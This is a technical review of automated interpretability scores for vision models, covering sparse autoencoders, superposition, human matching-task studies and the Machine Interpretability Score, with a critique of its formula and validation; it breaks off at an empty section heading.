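# Automated interpretability scores for features of vision models

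## Channels, dictionary directions and what a score should measure

An automated interpretability score is a program's numerical estimate of how easily a person could understand what a unit inside a neural network responds to. In computer vision, the units are often the channels of a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. Such a network has thousands of channels, and people can look closely at only a few of them. Some algorithms find other directions inside the network that may be easier to understand than the channels, and researchers also hope to use the scores to compare the two.

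### From an image to one number per channel

An image enters a convolutional network as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, for instance three positions high and three wide. Each filter slides over the grid. At every position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant. The layer then usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, high where the input resembles the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. This grid is called a channel (many papers call it a feature map, an activation map or a neuron). The next layer's filters slide over these channels, so later channels can respond to things as complex as a dog's snout.

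A whole grid is awkward to rank images by, so researchers usually average it. If channel *i* has the value $A_i(h,w)$ at row *h* and column *w* of a grid with *H* rows and *W* columns, its activation for image *x* is

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} A_i(h,w).$$

The average discards the location of a channel's response. A strong response in a small patch can also have the same average as a faint response spread over the whole image. Since averaging leaves one number per channel, a layer with 256 channels turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. This list can be treated as a point in a space with 256 axes, called the layer's activation space.

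*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) treats channels and other directions in activation space alike. The term "unit" covers both. A channel is one axis of the space. Any other direction *u* also gives one number per image, the dot product $f(x)\cdot u$, which is a weighted sum of the channel activations.

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run a set of images, called the probe set, through the network and record the unit's activations. The probe set is often ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs on which many classifiers are trained. If the probe set doesn't contain what a unit responds to, the recorded activations will show only the unit's response to the nearest substitute.

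The usual evidence about a unit is its top images, the ones in the probe set that activate it most, but these can mislead. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that a unit sensitive to feathers would probably have birds as its top images. A viewer could not then tell whether feathers, beaks or blue sky drove the response. Top images also show only a unit's strongest responses, so Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled examples from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest recorded activation.

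### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers call them polysemantic. Klindt and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neurons and three kinds of image (horses, cars and cats), where the first neuron fires for cars and cats alike. An arrangement that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through for three unnamed features puts numbers on such a case. Three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Turned to fit the example, they give these channel values, taken before any ReLU so that negative numbers can occur:

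| Image contains | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | −1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cat | 0.5 | −0.87 |

The top images of channel 1 are a mix of cars and cats, but the two channels together separate cars, cats and horses. The dot product of an image's two channel values with the car direction (0.5, 0.87) is 1 for a car and −0.5 for a horse or a cat, and a ReLU sets the −0.5 to 0. So this layer has a clean "car" unit, which is a direction across both channels rather than a single channel.

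Crowding distorts the readings, an effect the literature calls interference. An image with both a car and a cat gives the values (1, 0), and the reading along the car direction is then 0.5 instead of 1. An image with all three features in equal strength gives (0, 0), the same as an image with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two apart. The scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few occur in any one image.

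The superposition hypothesis is that real networks represent many more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in very small networks trained on synthetic data. When five features were nearly always present, a network with two dimensions represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

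When directions outnumber dimensions, some must overlap, but the overlap can be smaller in a space with more dimensions. Among three directions in a plane, the largest overlap (the dot product between two directions of length one, ignoring sign) is at least 0.5. A general lower bound that Shi and colleagues quote drops to about 0.06 for 2,048 directions in 256 dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from toy models to real networks.

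A channel can also be polysemantic without superposition. Take two features on perpendicular directions, one per channel, and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each channel now responds to both features, but the directions still do not overlap, and reversing the rotation recovers both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of feature directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features, not by how individual channels respond. The distinction makes little practical difference when looking for interpretable units, because with or without superposition, some other direction is cleaner than the polysemantic channel.

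However, a convolutional network applies its ReLU to each channel separately, which makes the channel axes special and somewhat encourages features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues cite the curve detectors of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) as channels that do correspond to clear features. Channels are therefore a serious baseline that a dictionary has to beat.

### Dictionary directions and sparse autoencoders

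A dictionary direction is a direction in a layer's activation space that an algorithm has found. The algorithm can be simple. In K-means clustering, for example, it groups similar activation vectors and takes the centre of each group as a direction. The most common choice in recent work is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) gives the basic form. For an activation vector *x* with *d* entries, the encoder computes

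$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}),$$

where *z* has *n* entries, and the decoder computes the reconstruction

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and $z_i$ is the amount of direction *i* in the input. When researchers score a dictionary direction from an SAE, $z_i$ normally serves as its activation. Training minimises

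$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in *z*, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code and usually a worse reconstruction.

L0 is the average number of nonzero entries in *z* for one input. An SAE with an L0 of 30 uses, on average, 30 of its directions to explain an activation vector. Training does not penalise L0 directly because a count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. The loss penalises a smoother substitute instead, but this also suppresses weak features. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) explains that top-k SAEs avoid this by keeping the *k* largest entries for each input and setting the others to zero.

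The expansion factor, *n* divided by *d*, is the size of the dictionary relative to the layer. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) puts the usual range at 2 to more than 100. *EXPOSE* (2026), which applies an SAE to a vision model for pathology images, uses a factor of 5 on 768 dimensions, giving 3,840 directions.

Convolutional layers produce a vector of channel values at every position of the grid. Gorton trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1, with expansion factors from 2 to 8, using activation vectors from ten positions per image rather than spatial averages. Most positions, such as plain background, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activation. Averaging over positions before or after the dot product gives the same result for a fixed direction *u*, but the order matters for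 an SAE because it applies a ReLU after the dot product. Encoding the average can therefore give different activations than averaging the codes, and so different top images for the same dictionary entry.

None of this guarantees that an SAE finds the features a network actually has. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe the encoder as a fast substitute for sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation vector. They cite a proof that the substitute falls short of the best possible recovery. Because nobody knows the true features of a trained network, the dictionary can't be checked against them as it can in a toy model, and the paper proposes interpretability scores as a proxy. This assumes that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture, so that a unit for elephants is easier to interpret than one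 for elephants and balls. If so, a dictionary with a higher average score is probably closer to the true features.

The assumption that people can recognise what a genuine feature represents is plausible for a feature that responds to elephants, but less secure in general. Elhage and colleagues chose not to define features as things people can understand, because a network might detect real structure that people do not at first recognise, such as a chemical structure involved in protein folding. A genuine feature could therefore receive a low score.

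### Models that compare images and words

Most automated scores use a second network, such as CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training on captioned images moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a phrase's vector then measures how well the phrase fits the image. Given a list of candidate words, a program can look for those whose vectors are closest to the vectors of the images that activate a unit most strongly.

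Perceptual similarity models compare images with other images. LPIPS passes two images through a pretrained convolutional network and adds up the distances between their feature maps at several layers, using learned weights. DISTS combines similarity in structure and texture. The more recent DreamSim takes the cosine similarity of representations from several vision networks fine-tuned on human judgments of image pairs, according to Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

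All of these models score one pair at a time, so they cannot use the context that people pick up from the whole set of examples. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues illustrate this limitation with words. Given *apple*, *orange* and *android*, a person thinking of fruit will set *android* apart, while a person thinking of phones will set *orange* apart.

### Predictable, nameable, correctly named

"Interpretable" can refer to at least three properties of a unit, and the methods for scoring units do not all measure the same one.

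A unit is predictable if someone who has seen images that activate it strongly and weakly can tell which of two new images will activate it more. The matching task measures this with human raters, and the Machine Interpretability Score replaces the raters with a perceptual similarity model. Scores based on how similar a unit's top-activating images are also measure predictability, but less directly. None of these methods describes the unit in words.

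Labelling methods address whether a unit can be named, using CLIP or a captioning model to attach a word or a sentence to it. They generally return their best phrase for any unit, even one that no phrase fits, so a label is weak evidence that the unit can be named.

A unit's name must be tested separately for correctness, by checking whether it predicts the unit's activations on images that were not used to choose it. Research on language models already separates these steps. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard pipeline in which one stage writes an explanation and another scores it by how well it predicts activations. The separate test is needed because explanations may be wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues note that follow-up work on the first system of this kind found potential problems with the correctness of its explanations.

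A unit can easily have some of these properties without the others. Raters could do well on the feather unit by matching birds with birds, even though "bird" would be the wrong name for it. A unit for a particular weave of texture may be perfectly predictable and have no short name in English. The car-and-cat channel is polysemantic, but "cars or cats" describes its strong responses correctly, and a rater who sees both kinds among the examples may well choose the right new image. A high predictability score therefore does not prove that a unit has a single meaning. None of the three properties establishes that the network relies on the unit for its output, and testing that requires an intervention on the unit.

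Human answers remain the reference for predictability, but they are expensive. In the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, crowd workers did the matching task for 767 units in nine models, which cost at least 12,000 US dollars. The researchers estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units in the same way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around 25,000 dollars.

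## The human matching task that automated scores imitate

In the matching task, a rater looks at twenty photographs on one screen. The nine on the right activate the unit strongly, and the nine on the left activate it weakly. The two in the middle are query images, one of each kind, and the rater has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. For a unit that responds to stripes, the right-hand set might contain zebras, deckchairs and barcodes, the left-hand set plain walls and open sky, and the query images might be a striped shirt and a bowl of soup.

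Zimmermann and colleagues asked crowd workers which query image matched the right-hand set better, so the workers didn't need to know anything about neural networks. Workers clicked a number from 1 to 3 to show their confidence and then saw whether they had chosen correctly. The share of correct answers for a unit is its Human Interpretability Score (HIS). A unit that nobody understands should score about 0.5, the average result of guessing.

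### Where the images come from

Zimmermann and colleagues took all the images for each unit from the two ends of its activation range. They ran ImageNet's training images, about 1.28 million of them, through each network and sorted them by the unit's activation. For the unit's 20 trials, the 180 strongest images served as references and the next 20 as queries. To keep the trials comparable, they split the references into nine groups of 20 by rank and gave each trial one image from each group. They chose the most weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

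The strong query was therefore always among the top 200 images, or about 0.016 per cent of the set. The researchers chose this range to start with the easiest version of the task.

The study used ten of the 20 trials and collected three answers to each, for a total of 30 answers per unit. If raters solve 80 per cent of a unit's trials, a score from 30 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This is precise enough for an average over many units, but the score for any single unit is rough.

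### Natural images against synthetic ones

The task began as a test of feature visualisation, a method that makes an image for a unit by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Unlike a photograph, such an image should contain only what activates the unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these images help people predict activations, using photographs as a simple baseline.

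In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels of InceptionV1. The researchers had picked 36 at random and nine because they looked interpretable. The query images were always photographs. Participants chose correctly 92 ± 2 per cent of the time with photographs as references and 82 ± 4 per cent with synthetic images (margins are two standard errors). Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic images. Without references, they were close to chance.

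The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and 80 channels. With nine strong and nine weak references, accuracy was 91 per cent for photographs and 72 per cent for synthetic images. Laypeople did about as well as experts, so it was reasonable to move the task to crowd workers. With only one strong reference and no weak ones, accuracy fell to 73 per cent for photographs and about 64 per cent for synthetic images.

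Borowski and colleagues argue that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. For scoring units, this seems to us a good answer to the objection that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the queries are photographs too. Their other caveats matter more here. They made every design choice to get the best possible performance, so the accuracies are closer to an upper bound than to a typical level of understanding. They also warn that the task does not support judgments about other uses, such as comparing different networks.

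Interviews after the experiment gave further reason for caution. A few participants said they sometimes worked by elimination, choosing one query because the other clearly belonged with the weak images. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer and could not explain how.

### Nine models and the IMI dataset

Zimmermann and colleagues then used the task to compare networks and test whether larger models and larger training sets make individual units easier to understand. One might expect this because a larger network has more units and so less need for superposition, and models trained on more data make more human-like decisions.

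Seven of the nine models were convolutional, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The other two were vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process one vector per patch. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet alone. The researchers drew about 84 units from each model by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, since later layers usually have more channels and would otherwise dominate the sample.

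With photographs as references, all nine models scored about 80 per cent, and most differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the ViT did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the comparison. Classification accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60 to 85 per cent across the models and had no visible relation to their scores. Photographs also led to higher scores than synthetic images in every model where the researchers tested both.

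Scale therefore helped little, if at all. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, the smallest they thought would matter in practice, so they could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points.

Individual units varied far more than model averages did. The researchers looked for simple causes in the activation patterns, such as whether a unit is easier to interpret when its response is concentrated in one part of the image or when it responds to few images. Neither property reliably predicted how easy a unit was. They released the answers as a dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), so that others could look for better predictors and build automated scores. It contains more than 130,000 answers on 767 units and records the choice, confidence rating, reaction time and images shown for each answer. About 76,000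 answers passed all the quality checks, which excluded workers who rushed or failed obvious trials, among others.

### Less extreme queries

A score of 80 per cent on the easiest version of the task might still reflect a shallow understanding. To test this, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method. They still took the reference images from the extremes of each unit's activations, but drew the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile.

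Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and continued to fall after that. With synthetic references on ResNet-50, it came close to chance. In a set of 1.28 million images, the step to the 99th percentile moves the strong query from the top 200 to around rank 13,000, though the researchers describe it as a small change. The size of a unit's drop was largely unrelated to its score on the easy task, so a high HIS does not guarantee that people can predict the unit's moderate responses.

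The harder task would be unfair if moderate activations reflected different behaviour of the unit than extreme ones. The researchers checked 15 GoogLeNet units and found that each unit's activations formed a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster at the high end. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a unit that responds to both cars and cats could also produce a single peak, with more cars among the highest activations and more cats among the lower ones.

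### Choosing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the task has a more basic flaw. They show a trial in which corn dominates the weak references and one of the queries. A rater can see that the unit is "not a corn detector" and choose the other query without knowing what the unit responds to. Some participants in 2020 had described this exclusion strategy.

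A control experiment measured how well people score without informative references. It used trials from ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, two of the nine models, but replaced the strong references with images from the exact middle of the unit's activation ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. Raters should learn almost nothing about the unit from these images, so they should score 50 per cent.

On ResNet-50, 62 people gave 2,480 answers and got 60.0 per cent right (95 per cent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0). On ViT-B/32, 46 people gave 1,840 answers and got 53.6 per cent right (51.3 to 55.9). Both results are above chance, and they differ by more than sampling error would explain, so models that nobody understands can get different scores.

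This affects the comparison between the two. In the 2023 data, ResNet-50 had the higher score, but it also has the higher baseline:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with mid-ranked images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23 | 26.4 |

After baseline subtraction, the ViT is ahead (Colin and colleagues give its margin over the baseline as 27 points). We think the inflated baseline is well established, but we are much less sure of the reversed order. If answers are independent, the 3.4-point gap between the two differences has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it could be noise.

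Subtraction is also only one way to correct for a baseline. A model with a baseline of 60 per cent can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6 per cent can gain 46.4. ResNet-50 achieves 57.5 per cent of its possible gain and the ViT 56.9 per cent, so the two are practically tied. The safest reading is that the matching task doesn't show which of these two models is more interpretable. If baselines differ between models, they may also differ between channels and dictionary directions.

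### Clicking and describing instead

Colin and colleagues propose two other tests that have no wrong option to eliminate. In both, the participant sees a synthetic image for the unit, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the unit responds. A method called RISE produces the heatmaps by hiding random parts of an image and recording how the activation changes.

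The first test asks *where*. The participant sees a new photograph and clicks on the spot where the unit should respond. The score depends on the heatmap of the new photograph, which the participant does not see. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

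A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. The formula adjusts for the shape of the heatmap. A click on a pixel hotter than 90 per cent of the image scores 0.9 if the response is diffuse and the mean is above half of the pixels ($p_\mu = 0.5$). The same click scores 0.75 if a small hot patch pulls the mean above 80 per cent of the pixels ($p_\mu = 0.8$).

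Random clicks do not always score 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. Averaged over the whole image, they score $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.5 for the diffuse heatmap and 0.35 for the concentrated one. Someone who has learned nothing about the unit will also probably click on the main object rather than at random, and will often be right if the unit responds to objects. A control with uninformative examples would measure this effect, as it did for the matching task, but the study does not report one for clicking.

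In the second test, the participant writes a short description of what the unit responds to and rates their confidence in it. To score the description's plausibility, the researchers cropped each of the nine photographs to the area around the unit's strongest response and averaged the CLIP cosine similarities between the description and the crops. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 for descriptions paired with images from other units. A separate agreement score uses a sentence encoder to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit are.

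CLIP produced the original scores but was also one of the models under test, so the researchers scored all 4,470 descriptions again with six other image-text encoders. The new scores' correlations with the originals ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 in the appendix table, though the main text gives 0.74 to 0.94. The order of the models in the middle changed somewhat, but every encoder ranked the same model first and SigLIP's units last among the five models of equal size, including the SigLIP encoder.

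### Results on six vision transformers

The study applied these tests to six vision transformers and no convolutional networks. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained to classify labelled images. The other four were general-purpose "foundation" models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text.

The units were dictionary directions from top-k SAEs, with 38 active directions per patch and an expansion factor of 10. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers tested the three directions that mattered most to the model's classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different directions per model, most with only a few answers each. A pilot had shown that, for estimating a model's average, it is better to test more units than to collect more answers about each one. After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400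 answers from 377 people. The table gives the median scores, with the clicking score multiplied by 100:

| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to these scores, as they were most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on clicking and agreement.

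ViT-B's lead looks fairly robust. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, every model's score fell, but ViT-B remained first and SigLIP last. The smaller supervised model, ViT-S, dropped below both CLIP and DINOv3. The SAEs are another possible source of error, because they reconstructed the supervised models' activations less completely than those of the foundation models and may have missed parts of the supervised models that are hard to interpret. However, Colin and colleagues point out that ViT-S and ViT-B differed by 5.7 points in their clicking scores despite almost identical reconstruction quality.

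The study also concludes that interpretability is unrelated to model performance. We are more doubtful about this, because six models are too few to show that no relation exists. For instance, the correlation between plausibility and image segmentation performance was −0.77, which would be strong if it held up, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

The same caution applies to the positive findings. Models whose units respond in small, confined areas had higher scores, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across the three measures. Models whose measure of similarity matched people's broad categories also scored higher on one dataset, but the result was not significant on a second. The first finding and the 2023 study, where concentrated responses did not make units easier to interpret, could both be right despite their apparent conflict. The 2023 study compared channels within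 each network on the matching task, while this one compared model averages on different tests.

### What the matching task still measures well

Elimination explains only part of raters' success on the matching task. For ResNet-50, raters scored 33 points above chance in the original version and 10 points above chance when the strong references were uninformative. For ViT-B/32, they scored 30 and 3.6 points above chance. Most of their success therefore depended on seeing what activates the unit strongly, which is what the task was meant to test.

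The task is most trustworthy for comparisons within one network that use the same units. One such comparison is the drop in accuracy when queries are less extreme and the references stay the same. Another is the advantage of photographs over synthetic images, which remained when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strong reference and no weak ones to use for elimination. Ranking different units of the same network is less reliable because the control experiment gives only one baseline per model, and elimination probably helps people more on units whose weak images share an obvious theme than on units whose weak images have no clear theme.

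The matching task also has an advantage over its proposed replacements because the network's own activations determine the correct answer, whereas the clicking test relies on a heatmap method and the description test on CLIP. Raters only judge which images look alike, without having to put anything into words, so a perceptual similarity model can replace them in the Machine Interpretability Score.

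## How the Machine Interpretability Score works and how well it predicts people

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which comes from a program that does the matching task in place of people. They checked the score against the human answers in IMI.

### From image similarities to a score

Call the strong references $E^+$, the weak references $E^-$, and the strong and weak queries $q^+$ and $q^-$. Let $f(a,b)$ be the similarity of two images, for which Zimmermann and colleagues used DreamSim's cosine similarity. For each query, the program averages the similarity to the nine images in a reference set:

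$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E} f(q,e).$$

It then subtracts each query's similarity to the weak references from its similarity to the strong ones:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-),\qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-).$$

For an easy unit, the strong query looks more like the strong references, which makes $\Delta_+$ positive. The weak query looks more like the weak references, which makes $\Delta_-$ negative. The gap $D=\Delta_+-\Delta_-$ therefore measures how clearly the similarities favour the right answer. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns the gap into a probability of choosing correctly, and the MIS is the average of this probability over 20 trials:

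$$p=\sigma(\alpha D),\qquad \mathrm{MIS}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}p_i.$$

*p* is 0.5 when there is no gap, approaches 1 as the gap grows, and falls below 0.5 if the similarities favour the wrong query. The HIS counts right and wrong answers, whereas the MIS gives partial credit, so a near tie contributes about 0.5 whichever query is slightly favoured. Two units can therefore have different MIS values even if the program would pick the right query in all 20 trials for both.

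A unit's MIS depends on the kind of explanation used, so the same unit gets a different score when the reference images are synthetic instead of photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs for all their main results.

### The constant α

The constant α controls how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5 as the gap grows. Zimmermann and colleagues used a random 5 per cent of the IMI units, about 38 of the 767, to choose α = 0.16 so that the machine scores would cover about the same range as the human ones. Since α is the only number they fitted to human answers, they had little opportunity to overfit the dataset.

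The formula as printed cannot have produced the published scores. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so *D* can be at most 4. With the multiplier of 0.16, the highest possible score is σ(0.64), or about 0.65, yet the paper reports groups of units with an average MIS of 0.99. This may be a misprint, and it also occurs in the February 2024 preprint by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

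The calculation probably divides the gap between cosine similarities by 0.16. A score of 0.99 then requires a gap of about 0.74, and a score of 0.63 requires about 0.09, which are both plausible. We infer this from the published scores, and rescaling the similarities before the sigmoid would have the same effect. Anyone who reimplemented the score by multiplying by 0.16 instead would get 0.53 for a unit that should score 0.99, and almost every unit would land just above 0.5. The order of the units would hardly change, but the values would not be comparable with human accuracy.

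### A unit with one concept and a unit with two

An invented example, using division, shows how the score treats a polysemantic unit. Suppose that a unit responds equally to two unrelated concepts. Two images of the same concept have a similarity of 0.70, and an image of one concept has a similarity of 0.30 to an image of the other. The weak images are a miscellaneous collection with a similarity of 0.30 to each other and 0.25 to the strong images. On average, half of the strong references show the same concept as the strong query and half show the other concept, so their average similarity to the query is 0.50.

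| | One concept | Two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong query to strong references | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Strong query to weak references | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weak query to strong references | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weak query to weak references | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gap *D* | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| *D* / 0.16 | 3.125 | 1.875 |
| Probability of a correct choice | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The second concept lowers the unit's score by only nine points. With the same similarities, a unit with three equally common concepts scores 0.81, and one with ten scores 0.71. A very high MIS is therefore some evidence against a mixture, but 0.87 is an ordinary score for a single unit, because network averages in the 2024 study ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91.

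A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because the formula uses only the average similarity. A unit might respond only to chairs, photographed from many angles and in many rooms. If those photographs have an average similarity of 0.50, the unit scores 0.87, the same as a unit that responds to two uniform concepts with the same average similarity.

People can also match a car to the cars in a mixed set of cars and cats, so this behavior is consistent with how people do the task. But it makes the MIS a poor detector of polysemantic units, because the averaging discards information about whether the strong images fall into separate groups. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) has separate scores for "clarity", which is how easy the common theme of a unit's example images is to understand, and "polysemanticity", which is whether the images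 contain several distinct meanings. User studies compared both scores with human perception.

### The elimination shortcut is in the formula

The elimination strategy that Colin and colleagues criticise in the human task, and that Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper, can also raise the MIS. Rearranging the gap shows how:

$$D=\underbrace{\left[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^-,E^+)\right]}_{\text{from the strong references}}+\underbrace{\left[s(q^-,E^-)-s(q^+,E^-)\right]}_{\text{from the weak references}}.$$

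A unit can score 0.90 even if its strong images have nothing in common. Suppose every similarity involving those images is 0.25, while the weak images are all plain backgrounds with a similarity of 0.60 to each other. The strong references then contribute nothing to the gap, but the weak references contribute 0.35, which gives the score of 0.90. This is higher than the score of the two-concept unit in the table, although nobody could explain this unit's strong responses.

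The numbers are invented, and we don't know how often real units come close to this case. We could find out with little effort by repeating Colin and colleagues' control experiment with the similarity model, which would give a machine baseline for every unit.

### Computing cost

The score takes little compute because most of the work happens only once. One pass of the ImageNet training set through a network gives the activations of all its units, and sorting them yields both the references and the queries. DreamSim vectors do not depend on the network being scored, so a program can compute each image's vector once and store it. A trial then takes 36 cosine similarities (two queries times 18 references), and a unit takes 720.

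Zimmermann and colleagues report that scoring every unit of a network took less than an hour on average on a single older graphics processor, such as an RTX 2080 Ti or a V100. They estimate that all the experiments in the paper took about 1,000 processor hours. Synthetic references would take much more computation, since the program has to optimise the pixels of each image over hundreds of steps.

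### Why agreement across models is the weaker evidence

In the validation, MIS and HIS agree most closely on model averages. Across the conditions in IMI, the average scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.98, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, and a Spearman correlation of 0.94, which measures how similarly the two scores rank the conditions. For individual units, both correlations are 0.80.

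The lower number is the better evidence, as Zimmermann and colleagues' comparison of three similarity models makes clear:

| Similarity model | Correlation across models (Pearson / Spearman) | Correlation across units |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.52 |

LPIPS makes mediocre predictions for individual units but reproduces the model averages almost perfectly, because its errors on single units largely cancel. If the errors are independent, averaging over 84 units makes them about nine times smaller. The correlation across models can therefore reach 0.98 even when predictions for individual units are quite poor.

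The model comparison also has only 14 points. They come from nine networks, two of which the researchers tested in several settings. All nine networks scored about 80 per cent on the standard task, but the 14 human averages cover a much wider range. We suspect that much of this range comes from the settings with less extreme queries. If so, part of the correlation arises because those queries make the task harder for both people and machines, and that part is little evidence that the score can rank networks on the same task.

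The model comparison also has the same weakness as the human scores, because an automated score can agree perfectly with people and still repeat a bias in the task. In the 2024 results, ResNet-50 has a higher average MIS than ViT-B/32, the same order as in the raw human data, but Colin and colleagues' control experiment put that order in doubt.

### Individual units and the noise ceiling

The MIS has a correlation of 0.80 with human scores across units, and even a perfect predictor would not reach 1 because the human scores are noisy. Zimmermann and colleagues used simulated answers to estimate the noise ceiling at a Pearson correlation of about 0.82. The MIS therefore accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in human scores between units, while a perfect predictor would account for about 67 per cent.

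The ceiling of 0.82 is an estimate, and the paper's appendix is unclear about how it was calculated. According to the appendix, the researchers drew new human answers at random, using each unit's HIS as the probability of a correct answer, and correlated the results with the MIS. This adds noise to scores that are already noisy, so it should give a correlation below 0.80, not above it. The description probably leaves out a step. We would treat 0.82 as approximate and conclude only that IMI leaves little room to show that a better score improves on the MIS. Zimmermann and colleagues make the same point and say that judging future improvements might take more human answers.

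In their preprint, Zimmermann and colleagues also sorted the units by MIS into 20 groups of equal size and compared each group's average HIS with its MIS. The correlation was 0.99, so on average people do better as the machine score rises, across the whole range. This tests calibration and doesn't show how much the two scores disagree within each group. DISTS also reaches 0.98 to 0.99 on this check and LPIPS reaches 0.95, for the same reason that they do well on model averages.

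The 767 units come from many layers in each of nine networks, so the unit-level correlation partly reflects differences between networks and between layers. The correlation could be lower when ranking units from a single layer, where scores span a narrower range. This matters for comparing dictionary directions with channels, but IMI has too few units per layer to settle it.

The score also worked with synthetic references, at least for model-level averages. Without refitting α, the correlation was 0.95 (Pearson) and 0.88 (Spearman). This is encouraging rather than strong evidence, because such averages are an easy test for a score.

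### Predictions made before the human test

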